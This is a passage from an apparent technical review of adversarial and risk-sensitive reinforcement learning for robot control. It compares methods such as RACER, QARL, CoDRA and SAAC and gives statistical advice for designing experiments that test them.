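RACER's risk also depends only on the current state and hand-set thresholds, not on a return distribution, and the protagonist still maximises an ordinary expected return with an entropy bonus. A walker whose returns vary widely between episodes has a low R whenever it is upright and slow. The thresholds are debatable too. The uprightness threshold of 1 means a perfectly vertical torso, so R is above zero in almost every state, and the third term counts speed as a danger even though the task is to run.

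Wu and colleagues compared three adversaries on Walker-Run, with five training runs each. One attacked less in risky states, one attacked harder there, and one ignored risk. Attacking less gave the highest returns and the least variation between runs. Attacking harder made training unstable and gave the protagonist a lower final return. This comparison is the most direct evidence against continuing to attack a failing robot, but it comes from one task. Also, if each learning curve shows the return against that run's own adversary, a weaker adversary would raise the curve even if the protagonist had learned no more.

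A test against newly trained adversaries avoids this problem. RACER adds its changes to QARL, an earlier method explained below, so the comparison with QARL matters most. The table gives the mean return and its standard deviation over five runs:

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 299.9 ± 46.7 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 190.1 ± 190.7 |
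| Cheetah-Run | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but the spreads overlap heavily. On Walker-Run, its lead over QARL is 46 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −22 to 114. On Hopper-Stand, the lead is 45 points, but the interval runs from about −240 to 330, so that result provides almost no evidence of a difference. None of the four differences from QARL is statistically significant on its own. If the Walker-Run lead is real, detecting it reliably would take roughly 17 runs per method.

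The table also cannot show that easing off was responsible, because RACER makes a second change. It adds a penalty to the critics' training loss when the two critics disagree:

(q₀ − q₁)² / (4(S + δ)),

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates, S is their average size and δ is a small constant. In a separate test of how well the policies coped with changed masses and friction, Wu and colleagues varied only the weight of this penalty. The best weight raised the Walker-Run score from 213.6 to 263.5. They label the version with a weight of zero "QARL", so the risk term was apparently switched off throughout. The critic penalty alone may therefore account for a gain as large as RACER's whole lead in the table, though the two tests measure different things. A weight ten times larger scored 205.2, slightly worse than no penalty, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

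In tests that removed one component at a time, the risk term seemed to help mainly by speeding up early learning, and the critic penalty by making training steadier. This is plausible because weakening the adversary should matter most at the start, when the protagonist can barely walk and is most easily overwhelmed.

### QARL: an adversary that begins by making mistakes

RACER weakens the adversary in particular states. QARL (quantal adversarial reinforcement learning) weakens it early in training instead, by making it choose its attacks carelessly. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, add a bonus for randomness to each player's objective:

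max_μ min_ν J(μ, ν) + ηH(μ) − T H(ν).

H is the entropy of a policy, which measures how random it is, and the temperature T sets how much the adversary values randomness. At equilibrium, the adversary picks attack b in state s with probability proportional to exp(−J(s, b)/T), where J(s, b) is the protagonist's expected return after that attack. Game theorists call this a *quantal response equilibrium*. It describes players who make mistakes, but worse ones less often. The adversary is completely random when T is very high, and always chooses the most damaging attack as T approaches zero.

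The schedule moves from high temperatures to low ones. Each of the 200 rounds works as follows:

1. Draw several temperatures from the current distribution.
2. Let the adversary play and learn at each temperature, then let the protagonist do the same. Both policies receive the temperature as an input.
3. Move the distribution of temperatures towards a target with an average of 0.001, as far as two limits permit. The protagonist's estimated return must stay above a floor, and the distribution may change only a little per round.

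If the return drops below the floor, the temperature stays the same or rises again. The floors are low. In the hopping task the floor is a return of 5 out of a possible 500, so it guards only against a near-total collapse. Reddi and colleagues found that when the limit on how much the temperature can change per round was too loose, the adversary changed faster than the protagonist could adapt. When the limit was too tight, the adversary still acted partly at random at the end of training.

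In theory the adversary starts by choosing attacks completely at random, but the experiments start at an average temperature of only 0.05, where its choice is close to random only if the attacks do nearly equal damage. Suppose two attacks would leave the protagonist with returns of 5.00 and 5.01. At a temperature of 0.05 the adversary chooses the more damaging one 55% of the time, and at 0.001 almost always. If the returns were 5.0 and 5.5, it would choose the more damaging one almost every time even at 0.05.

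Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks with ten training runs each. The table gives the average change relative to SAC trained without an adversary. "Robustness" means the return under changed physical properties such as mass and friction, with no adversary present.

| Method | What it limits during training | Return against a newly trained adversary | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
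| QARL | The adversary's rationality | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | Nothing beyond the maximum force | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force Curriculum | The maximum force, using QARL's schedule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | The maximum force, on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |

The comparison with Force Curriculum is the most informative because both methods advance only when the protagonist is coping. Limiting rationality may have worked better because a careless adversary with full force still pushes hard in many directions, while a skilful one with little force can only push gently. The experiments don't test this explanation.

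The difference between QARL and RARL was clearest in a maze where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal through a crosswind that the adversary controlled. RARL learned a policy that never reached the goal. The QARL robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it still reached the goal when the wind was four times as strong as in training. But QARL's advantage may not be general. When Wu and colleagues reused QARL's published code and settings, plain RARL had a slightly higher mean than QARL on two of the four tasks.

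Other researchers use simpler rules to match the adversary to the protagonist. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* aims for an adversary that wins 30% of the time. After each batch, the program raises the turbulence by 5% if the adversary won less than 20% of episodes and lowers it by 5% if the adversary won more than 40%. For driving, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a schedule to set how aggressive hostile scenarios are and how often they occur, because frequent aggressive scenarios can destabilise a new policy.

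Whether the schedule responds to the protagonist seems to matter. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compared a steadily rising probability of attack with one that depended on the policy's performance, keeping the average exposure to attacks the same. The rising schedule made the robot perform worse under normal conditions, a problem the responsive schedule largely avoided.

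### Keeping part of the reward within reach

A schedule applies the same strength everywhere, yet a gust that is harmless in an open field can be fatal on a narrow bridge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the attack separately in each state. Let Q_best be the highest expected return possible after a given action without attacks, and Q_worst the highest possible under the worst attacks. An attack is permissible only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve at least

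Q_worst + p(Q_best − Q_worst),

where p is a share between 0 and 1. At p = 1 an attack may do no harm, and at p = 0 anything goes. (The paper writes this share as α. A larger α there means a weaker attack, and it is unrelated to the level of CVaR.)

Suppose a robot must cross a bridge to reach a goal worth 100, and the strongest wind would always blow it off, for a return of 0. With p = 0.6, every attack must leave the robot able to achieve a return of 60. In an open field, the adversary can use the strongest wind because it only delays the robot slightly. On the bridge, the adversary must weaken the wind enough that a well-adapted robot has at least a 60% chance of getting across.

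If the worst attacks could destroy all reward from every state, the required return would be a fixed fraction of the best return everywhere, so actions would rank the same as without attacks. The robot would learn to keep its balance on a dangerous route but never to choose a safer one. Its preferences change only when the permitted attacks are limited enough that some routes remain safer than others. Even then, it switches to a safer route only if the worst-case gain is more than about p/(1 − p) times the loss under normal conditions. At p = 0.6, a detour that loses 10 points under normal conditions has to improve the worst case by more than 15.

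With neural networks, nobody can compute the best policy against each attack, so Schott and colleagues substitute a slowly updated copy of the protagonist. A critic predicts the copy's return for a given attack size, and the program tries 40 sizes to find the largest permissible one. It then draws the actual size at random so that 99% of draws fall below that limit. Before the program cuts off extreme draws, the average size is about a fifth of the limit.

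The experiments used one robot, the half-cheetah, with three training runs per setting. The adversary altered the robot's observations but applied no forces. Each policy had 20 million steps of ordinary training, then 30 million under attack. Policies trained at a single attack size did well mainly at that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but training with reward-preserving attacks at p = 0.6 did better than random sizes at every strength tested and with no attack. Under two other kinds of attack, specialised policies were sometimes slightly ahead. The reward-preserving version had three settings to tune and the alternatives had one, so part of its lead could come from the extra tuning. It is still unknown whether the method would work when the adversary pushes the robot, as in RARL.

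Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, limit attacks on observations in a way that leads back to risk measures. Their adversary pays a penalty for straying from the noise that the designer expects. At each step it draws several noisy readings from the expected distribution and picks one at random, with a preference for readings that lead the protagonist to act badly. A temperature T sets how strong that preference is. The protagonist's value under this adversary is

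−T log E[exp(−V/T)],

where V is the value after a given reading and the average is over the expected noise. This is exactly the entropic score with β = 1/T. Suppose one reading in ten leads to a return of 0 and the others to 10. At T = 5 the adversary picks the harmful reading 45% of the time, and the score is 7.5, between the mean of 9 and the worst case of 0. Softening this adversary is therefore the same thing as making the protagonist less risk-averse towards sensor noise.

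### Making the adversary pay for its force

In *cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training*, or CoDRA, the adversary may push as hard as it likes within the usual limit, but large pushes have to earn their keep. *Taming the Adversary* introduced the method in 2026 with the objective

J = (expected discounted cost) / (expected discounted sum of squared forces).

The controller, which is the protagonist, tries to lower this ratio and the adversary tries to raise it. The training uses the logarithm of the ratio. Write C for the cost and F for the sum of squared forces. The controller then follows the gradient of C divided by C, which points the same way as in ordinary adversarial training. The adversary follows

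(gradient of C)/C − (gradient of F)/F,

so it gains from a stronger push only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. Making every force 10% larger raises F by 21%, and therefore pays only if the cost rises by more than 21%. A push that topples a pendulum can easily meet this condition. Pushing harder on a pendulum that has already fallen probably won't.

Taken literally, the ratio C/F would reward an adversary that does almost nothing. Suppose the cost C is 2 without any disturbance. A tiny force with F = 0.01 gives a ratio of about 200, while a strong one with F = 10 that raises the cost to 50 gives a ratio of only 5. The implementation adds 1 to both denominators in the gradients, which is roughly equivalent to using (C + 1)/(F + 1). The tiny force then scores about 3 and the strong one about 4.6, so the adversary again has an incentive to apply the stronger force.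 The constant therefore changes the adversary's incentives as well as acting as a numerical safeguard, and its effect depends on the scale of the costs and forces.

The experiments used 20 training runs per method, far more than the others in this section. The first task was to balance a double pendulum on a cart, where a fall ends the episode. The tests applied a constant sideways force:

| Force | Cost with CoDRA | Lowest cost among the other methods |
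|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 |

At a force of 4, the CoDRA controller fell in 8% of episodes, while the main alternatives, including RARL, fell in at least 54%. A controller trained with random pushes was the strongest competitor at forces of 0 and 2, so random pushes help but do not replace the learned adversary. CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of changed masses. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best alternative.

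On a single pendulum, CoDRA had no clear advantage. At a force of 6, its average cost was 34.1, against 28.5 for RARL and 28.8 for training with no adversary. A fall doesn't end the episode in that task, and an ordinary controller recovers fairly well. CoDRA probably did no better here because restraining the adversary helps only where an unrestrained one would do lasting harm. These tests used fixed forces and masses, so they don't show how CoDRA would perform against an adversary that had learned its weaknesses.

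### Varying the opponents' attitudes to risk

Instead of finding the right strength for one adversary, a designer can train the protagonist against several with different attitudes to risk. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, did this for competitive games, in a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. Their algorithm is a version of the policy-gradient method PPO called RPPO (risk-sensitive proximal policy optimisation). It gets its attitude to risk from an *expectile*, a kind of lopsided average. The update for the value of a state is

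V(s) ← V(s) + E[τ max(δ, 0) + (1 − τ) min(δ, 0)] / max(τ, 1 − τ),

where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) is the surprise after one step. At τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary Bellman update. At τ = 0.1 a bad surprise has its full effect and a good one only a ninth, which makes the agent risk-averse. At τ = 0.9 it is the other way round.

The earlier gamble returns 10 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. Its expectile is the value at which the weighted average gain above it equals the weighted average shortfall below it. The expectile is 0 at τ = 0.1, 8 at τ = 0.5 and 9.76 at τ = 0.9. A guaranteed return of 8 has an expectile of 8 at every τ, so the agent takes the guaranteed return when τ is below 0.5 and gambles when τ is above 0.5. Like RAM-Q, the method needs no distributional critic.

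In the two limits, the update becomes

V(s) = min over a and s′ of [r + γV(s′)] as τ approaches 0, and

V(s) = max over a and s′ of [r + γV(s′)] as τ approaches 1.

At the extremes, a risk-averse agent assumes that everything goes as badly as possible at every step, and a risk-seeking agent assumes that everything goes as well as possible. In a competitive game, most of the uncertainty about the next state comes from the opponent's move, so a very risk-averse agent prepares for the most damaging reply, while a very risk-seeking one counts on the opponent's mistakes. Because the agent weights good and bad outcomes unequally at every step, this is a dynamic risk measure, and the caution compounds over a long game.

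Jiang and colleagues prove that the update converges for a fixed policy at any τ strictly between 0 and 1, though more slowly near the extremes. With their discount factor of 0.995, the guaranteed progress per update at τ = 0.1 is a ninth of that at τ = 0.5. PPO's usual simple formula for combining rewards from many steps doesn't work here, so RPPO applies its update recursively over up to 50 steps. Training on one game took 10 hours instead of 7, and the estimates have some extra bias whenever τ is not 0.5.

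In a small grid world, the agent has to reach a flag without stepping into water while a wind blows it off course half the time. Agents with τ from 0.2 to 0.4 took the longest route, away from the water, and those with τ of 0.8 and 0.9 took the shortest, along the water's edge. At τ = 0.1 the agent was so cautious that it didn't always reach the flag.

For full games, Jiang and colleagues trained populations of five agents, with τ starting at 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Each agent played against randomly chosen current and past members of the population. An agent that fell too far behind copied the network and τ of a stronger one, then raised or lowered τ by up to 0.2. The population could thus move away from risk attitudes that led to losses.

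They used two games, a simple volleyball game and a wrestling match between four-legged robots. In wrestling, the risk-averse robots spread their legs and held their ground while the risk-seeking ones kept attacking. The table shows how often the best agent from the mixed population won against agents trained in other ways:

| Opponent's training | Volleyball | Wrestling |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play by a single agent | 64% | 67% |
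| Ordinary population | 56% | 63% |
| MEP, which rewards diversity | 64% | 58% |
| TrajeDi, which rewards diversity | 59% | 63% |
| Randomised rewards | 60% | 56% |
| DvD, which rewards diversity | 48% | 54% |
| PSRO, a game-theoretic method | 53% | 53% |

Each figure comes from 200 games, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The mixed population clearly beat single-agent self-play and was level with DvD and PSRO, but PSRO took almost three times as long to train. The ordinary population is the closest control, and the mixed population's result against it is outside the margin only in wrestling. Jiang and colleagues trained each method three times and entered only the best run, so the table doesn't show how reliably each one works.

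Both players in these games have the same abilities and goal, unlike a robot and the forces pushing it, but the idea carries over easily. A walking robot could train against one adversary that tries to cause rare falls and another that steadily hinders it. If one proved too destructive, the robot would still get useful practice against the other.

### Whether to attack in dangerous states

Pan and colleagues argue that a protagonist must experience disasters to learn to avoid them, while Wu and colleagues argue that it learns little from being attacked when it is failing. Both can be right, because how much the protagonist learns depends on whether its next action can still change the outcome.

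Imagine a robot that has started to lean. It can take a good step or a bad one, and the adversary may push it again:

| | Recovers after a good step | Recovers after a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| No further push | 80% | 20% |
| Another push | 10% | 5% |

Without the second push, about ten attempts at each step are enough to tell which step is better. With it, the same confidence takes about 430 attempts at each, because the robot usually falls whatever it does. The first push was useful because the robot has to lean to learn how to recover, but the second mostly wasted attempts. The robot would learn most here from an adversary that pushes until the robot leans and then stops.

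RACER's formula penalizes the adversary for every step that the robot spends in a risky state, so it also discourages the first push. A high enough weight on R could leave the robot with too little practice at recovering. A rule that limited the force only once the robot was leaning would still allow the first push but prevent the second. Reward-preserving attacks come closer to such a rule, because they permit a push into a dangerous state as long as the robot still has a good way to recover.

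A risk-seeking objective does not always reward the adversary for causing as many failures as possible, either. At the crossing in the earlier example, an adversary with a variance bonus scored higher with a crash rate of 52% than with certain crashes, and one that minimised CVaR at 0.1 gained nothing by raising the rate beyond 10%. These limits are faults in a worst-case opponent, but they could be useful in training because they leave the protagonist some successes to learn from. The 30% win rate targeted for the quadcopter's adversary lies between these two crash rates. An adversary that uses the standard deviation with a small weight, as in Minimax DSAC, has no such limit and would crash the car almost every time if it could.

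The two sides' experiments also conflict less than their arguments do. RARARL did best on its racetrack when the adversary sought risk, but that adversary controlled the car for only one step in eleven. The protagonist had already trained alone, and it usually had time to correct the steering before the next attack. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the adversary can push at every step from the first round. The kinds of risk also differ. RARARL's adversary favoured actions on which its value estimates disagreed, while the harsher adversary on Walker-Run attacked a robot that was already falling.

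An adversary that seeks out disasters is therefore most useful when the protagonist is already competent, when serious failures are too rare for it to meet by chance, and when its earlier decisions could have prevented them. Car collisions often meet these conditions. Weakening the adversary is better early in training, when failures are common anyway, and in tasks where mistakes are hard to undo. It is also the safer choice when rewards are sparse.

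Ending an episode once recovery is hopeless avoids some wasted training without weakening the adversary. Reddi and colleagues did this in the maze whenever the robot flipped over. This only partly solves the problem, since CoDRA's advantage was largest on the double pendulum, where every fall already ended the episode. If the adversary topples the pendulum within a second, the controller still gets very little practice at balancing.

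For a new task, it would be sensible to start with a careless or gentle adversary and a floor on the protagonist's return, and to add the risk-seeking term only once the protagonist copes with ordinary attacks. The floor should stay afterwards, because a risk-seeking adversary can find a new way to make the protagonist fail constantly at any point in training. This order is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested the combination.

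## Testing whether the risk terms helped

Training a risk-averse protagonist against a risk-seeking adversary adds an opponent to ordinary training and changes both players' objectives. If the resulting policy crashes less often than an ordinary one, any of these changes could be the reason. To find out which, an experimenter has to train separate policies with different combinations of these changes and test them all the same way.

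### Six training arms

An *arm*, as in a medical trial, is one version of the training. Six arms cover the combinations that matter here:

| | Risk-neutral protagonist | Risk-averse protagonist |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| Risk-neutral adversary | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
| Risk-seeking adversary | Arm 5 | Arm 6 |

Each question then has its own comparison:

| Question | Comparison |
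|---|---|
| Does risk aversion help a protagonist that trains alone? | 2 with 1 |
| Does an ordinary adversary help? | 3 with 1 |
| Does risk aversion add anything to an ordinary adversary? | 4 with 3 |
| Does a risk-seeking adversary help a risk-neutral protagonist? | 5 with 3 |
| Does a risk-seeking adversary help a risk-averse protagonist? | 6 with 4 |
| Does the adversary add anything to risk aversion alone? | 6 with 2 |

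Suppose the crash rates are 10% in arm 3, 8% in arm 4, 9% in arm 5 and 3% in arm 6. Each risk term alone lowers the crash rate by one or two percentage points, and the two together lower it by seven. A study with only arms 3 and 6 would find the seven-point drop but could not show whether one term or the combination caused it. RARARL's experiments with a learned adversary have the same limitation, and Minimax DSAC's experiments compared only arm 6 with arm 1.

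Showing that the two terms work better together takes more data than showing that the full method works. If crash rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each arm has 20 runs, the 7-point gain from the full method has a standard error of 1.6 points and is clear. Subtracting the gains of 2 points and 1 point from each term alone leaves an extra benefit of 4 points from combining them. Its standard error is 2.2 points, so the data are not quite enough to rule out chance.

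Everything else should stay the same across the arms. The risk-neutral arms should keep the distributional critic and set λ to 0 or α to 1, because learning the distribution can improve performance by itself. All adversaries should have the same maximum force and schedule. It also helps to fix how the finished policies choose actions, because an agent with a quantile critic can change its risk level after training, and if the arms differ in both training and deployment, the two effects can't be separated. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) trained agents on varied risk preferences and found less benefit when they chose actions by CVaR at 0.25 than when they used the whole distribution.

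In arms 4 and 5 the players have different attitudes to risk, so those games are not zero-sum. Both arms can stay in the test, but a poor result in arm 4 would not prove that risk aversion is useless, because the mismatch could have caused it.

### Equal training and fair tuning

Each arm should train for the same number of steps, not episodes. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one agent might spend 9,999 steps on its first episode while another spends 100, so equal numbers of episodes can mean very unequal experience. An agent that trains against an adversary usually gets less experience from the same number of episodes than one that trains alone, because its episodes end sooner, as when the adversary keeps knocking a robot over.

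It is less obvious whose steps to count. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) note in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that when the players take turns learning, the adversary needs its own experience, which roughly doubles the total. If the protagonist and the adversary each learn from a million steps, the arms without an adversary should ideally run twice, once for one million steps and once for two million. The shorter run shows whether an opponent makes the same amount of practice more useful, and the longer one shows whether adding an opponent helps more than doubling the protagonist's practice.

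Experimenters should tune λ and α under conditions that appear in neither the training nor the final test. For example, a walking robot might train at friction coefficients from 0.8 to 1.2, with 0.6 for tuning and 0.3 for the test. If experimenters tuned on the test conditions, they could pick whichever values happened to do well in the test.

An experiment in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* shows how easily this could happen. An agent had to cross a grid with lava while a light south wind sometimes turned it. The researchers then changed the wind and tried CVaR levels in steps of 0.1, with 100 episodes for each:

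| Wind in the test | Best level | Failure rate at the best level | Average over levels | Failure rate at the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

Chance alone could produce these gaps, though the paper concludes that the right level depends on the conditions and follows no obvious pattern. If every level had a true failure rate of 44%, the best of ten results from 100 episodes each would be about 36% on average, and the worst about 52%. The 34% for "CVaR at 0.9" in east wind is therefore probably due to luck.

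The more settings an experimenter tries, the better the best one looks. After choosing a setting, the experimenter should therefore measure it again with new training runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that random search over settings gave better average test results on two simple tasks when each candidate had more tuning seeds (a seed fixes the random numbers in a training run). The paper also warns that variation between seeds can distort comparisons of algorithms. Every arm should also get the same number of tuning trials, even though arm 6 has more settings than arm 1.

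### Choosing a task where risk matters

On some tasks the safest action is also the best on average, so a risk term doesn't change the agent's choice. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) avoids this by using five tasks in which the two differ, such as a maze with a short path past a guard and a longer, entirely safe path. On other tasks the agent can do little about risk. In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026), a risk-averse policy for assigning jobs lowered the average result from 2.449 to 2.432 and the spread from 0.608 to 0.585, over 10,000 test episodes. The paper explains that risk is hard to control in that problem. A null result there would be weak evidence about whether risk aversion helps on other tasks.

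### Three kinds of test

A sweep over physical parameters shows how well a policy copes with errors in the simulator. The experimenter freezes the trained policy, varies quantities such as mass and friction over a grid, and measures the return at each point with no adversary present. The grid has to include conditions far from those in training, because the benefit of a risk term may not appear closer in. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when the test environment differed substantially from training, agents that applied CVaR to their uncertainty about the environment had lower costs than agents that used the mean. When the change was small, the model that was best in training kept its advantage.

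Wu and colleagues run such a sweep every five training rounds and report the average over the grid. A claim about the worst case also needs the lowest point. Taking the lowest measured value makes a policy look worse than it is, because the lowest of 25 noisy measurements is usually low partly by chance. It is better to find the worst point with one set of episodes and measure it again with another.

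**Unseen opponents.** The frozen policy plays against adversaries it did not meet in training, taken from other training runs or other methods. This test can reveal whether a protagonist has adapted to the habits of its own training partner. All six arms should face the same opponents, none of which should have trained with any arm. The results apply only to the kinds of attack these opponents use.

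The most demanding test trains a new adversary against each frozen protagonist. Because the protagonist is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The result is still an optimistic estimate of the worst case, since a better adversary might do more damage. A careful experimenter therefore trains several adversaries from different random starts until they stop improving, then measures the most damaging one again on fresh episodes and reports that result. Some adversaries should minimise the mean return and others the CVaR or the time to a crash, since those trained only to lower the mean may miss rare crashes.

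Arms 1 and 2 need this test too. Wu and colleagues trained new adversaries against the policies from adversarial training, but not against the policy trained alone, on the grounds that it had no adversary. Its score in the same table comes from undisturbed episodes. An experimenter can still attack such a policy after training, and without that result the test cannot show whether training with an adversary helped.

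### Counting rare failures

For each test, researchers should report the mean return, the CVaR at a level fixed in advance, and the failure rate. The mean shows how much caution reduced the average return. The failure rate is the easiest to compare between studies because it doesn't depend on how the designers scaled the rewards.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes many episodes. If a policy crashes in 5% of episodes, the chance of seeing no crash in 20 episodes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If there is no crash in n episodes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 episodes without a crash, that limit is about 1%.

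Comparing two policies takes even more episodes. An experimenter needs about 900 per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 5% to 2.5%, and about 4,700 per policy if the fall is from 1% to 0.5%. Estimating CVaR also takes many episodes, because at level 0.1 it averages only the worst tenth of them, which is two in a test of 20.

More test episodes give a better estimate of how one trained policy behaves, but not of what the training method would produce next time. Suppose one arm of an experiment has five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, an average crash rate of 5%, and a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. Treating the 5,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 points, but the correct figure is about 1.8 because there are only five policies. Cutting the test to 100 episodes per policy would raise the standard error only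 to 2.0, and doubling the number of policies, still with 100 episodes each, would lower it to 1.4. It is therefore usually better to use the computing time for more training runs.

Some methods work in most runs and fail badly in a few. Patterson and colleagues found this with DQN on a simple navigation task, where about 5% of runs did very poorly. A set of ten runs has a 60% chance of including no such failure, which makes the method look better and steadier than it is. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately.

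A *confidence interval* shows how precisely the average is known, while a *tolerance interval* covers most individual runs. More runs shrink the confidence interval towards zero, but not the tolerance interval. Someone who will train one policy and put it in a car needs the tolerance interval. With 29 runs, an experimenter can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs would do better than the worst one so far. With five runs, the 90% falls to 55%.

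A popular alternative, the interquartile mean, drops the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging. It is stable, but it removes the extreme runs, which matter here. For example, Patterson and colleagues describe DQN agents that flew off into space in a landing task, and others that learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. It is also best to compute the CVaR separately for each trained policy and report the average and range, because if one policy in ten always fails, the CVaR at 0.1 of the pooled episodes describes only that policy.

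Risk terms might also make training more reliable. In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), two agents learned to chase a third whose policy was fixed. Five risk-averse runs had more consistent learning curves than five risk-neutral ones and about the same final performance. This suggests a benefit, but five runs are too few to estimate spread precisely. Even if the results were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

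### Risk-averse agents trained alone

There is more evidence for risk aversion without an adversary (arm 2 against arm 1) than for any comparison involving a risk-seeking adversary. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) trained three simulated walking and running robots with a distributional critic and a CVaR objective. They added random noise to the motor commands at four strengths, including zero, and tested each policy over 1,000 episodes, with five training runs per setting.

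On the two-legged BipedalWalker, every risk-averse setting did better than the risk-neutral one at every noise level, though random noise is a mild test. On the half-cheetah, the best setting was CVaR at level 0.9, which is only slightly risk-averse, and on a second walker it was level 0.5. (The paper's own α is 1 minus the level used here.) Singh and colleagues compared the levels using the test results themselves, so the best level's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. On the second walker, the best risk-averse policy also did better without noise, so part of its advantage may have come from learning the task better rather than from resisting disturbances.

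*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* tested a method called ARA, which lets the CVaR level change from state to state. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict its output. The prediction error u is large in states the agent has rarely visited. ARA sets the CVaR level to e⁻ᵘ, so the agent is more cautious in those states.

The researchers varied the friction and mass of two simulated robots by up to 20% in every episode. On a four-legged robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than those of the risk-neutral agent and three agents with fixed risk levels. The best fixed level on that robot was 0.25, but on a one-legged hopper 0.25 fell short and 0.75 did well. The agents had trained under the same random variation, so the experiment measures how well they handled varied conditions but does not test them in unfamiliar ones.

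Another task, walking over obstacles, shows why failure rates should be reported separately from returns. Average returns were fairly close, and agents with fixed CVaR levels of 0.5 and 0.75 earned slightly more than ARA. But by the end of training, ARA fell about four times less often than the risk-neutral agent and up to seven times less often than the fixed-level agents. These ratios suggest that some fixed-level agents fell more often than the risk-neutral one. On an easier walking task, ARA and the agent with a fixed level of 0.25 both earned less than the risk-neutral agent, which the paper attributes to weaker exploration. All of the paper's locomotion results come from five runs per method.

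More recent papers report larger gains. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses CVaR's imaginary opponent to generate training data. Its method, AD-RRL, trains a diffusion model, which builds data by removing noise step by step, to produce whole episodes. It then steers the model towards episodes with low returns, without making any episode more than 1/α times as likely as before, and trains the policy on these episodes.

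AD-RRL builds on PolyGRAD, an earlier method that uses the same kind of model without adversarial steering, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the risk term fairly well. Both trained with fixed physics. On the hopper, PolyGRAD scored slightly higher under normal conditions (3,347 against 3,280), but AD-RRL kept more of its return when the physics changed. AD-RRL also did better on average across the other changed conditions. Its performance dropped too when the changes were very large, though it stayed ahead of the alternatives. Foffano and colleagues suggest this is because the model generates only episodes that are plausible under the training physics. One would expect this limit with an adversary that can only reweight what already happens. AD-RRL also matched or beat the methods without a learned model on average, even when they were given twice as many steps.

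### SAAC: an adversary that never acts

*SAAC* (Flet-Berliac and Basu, 2022) compared an adversarial method directly with risk-averse distributional learning. Its adversary is a second policy that learns from the protagonist's own experience which actions are risky or likely to break a safety rule. It does not push the robot or control another vehicle. The game is not zero-sum, and the protagonist receives a bonus for behaving differently from the adversary.

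They tried three versions of the adversary on a walking task. The one based on a mean-deviation score had 19 failures on average, against 54 for the one based on CVaR and 49 for one that simply tried to break the rules. They took the best version to two tasks with a four-legged robot. One required it to keep its body upright and the other limited its joint angles and speeds. The table gives the number of failures during a million steps of training, with the standard deviation over nine runs:

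| Method | Upright rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 8,444 ± 696 | 12,583 ± 997 |
| TQC, a distributional method | 8,298 ± 698 | 11,739 ± 996 |
| TQC with CVaR | 6,298 ± 1,079 | 9,016 ± 1,011 |
| SAAC | 4,633 ± 657 | 8,069 ± 803 |

Learning the distribution made little difference by itself. Adding CVaR cut failures by about a quarter on both tasks, which is good evidence that risk aversion can make learning safer without an adversary. SAAC cut failures further, by 26% under the upright rule and 10% under the joint rule. The reduction under the upright rule is clear, but the one under the joint rule is only just larger than chance would explain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30 to 1,860 failures. SAAC also learned the tasks faster than soft actor-critic, so its lower failure count was not due to inaction.

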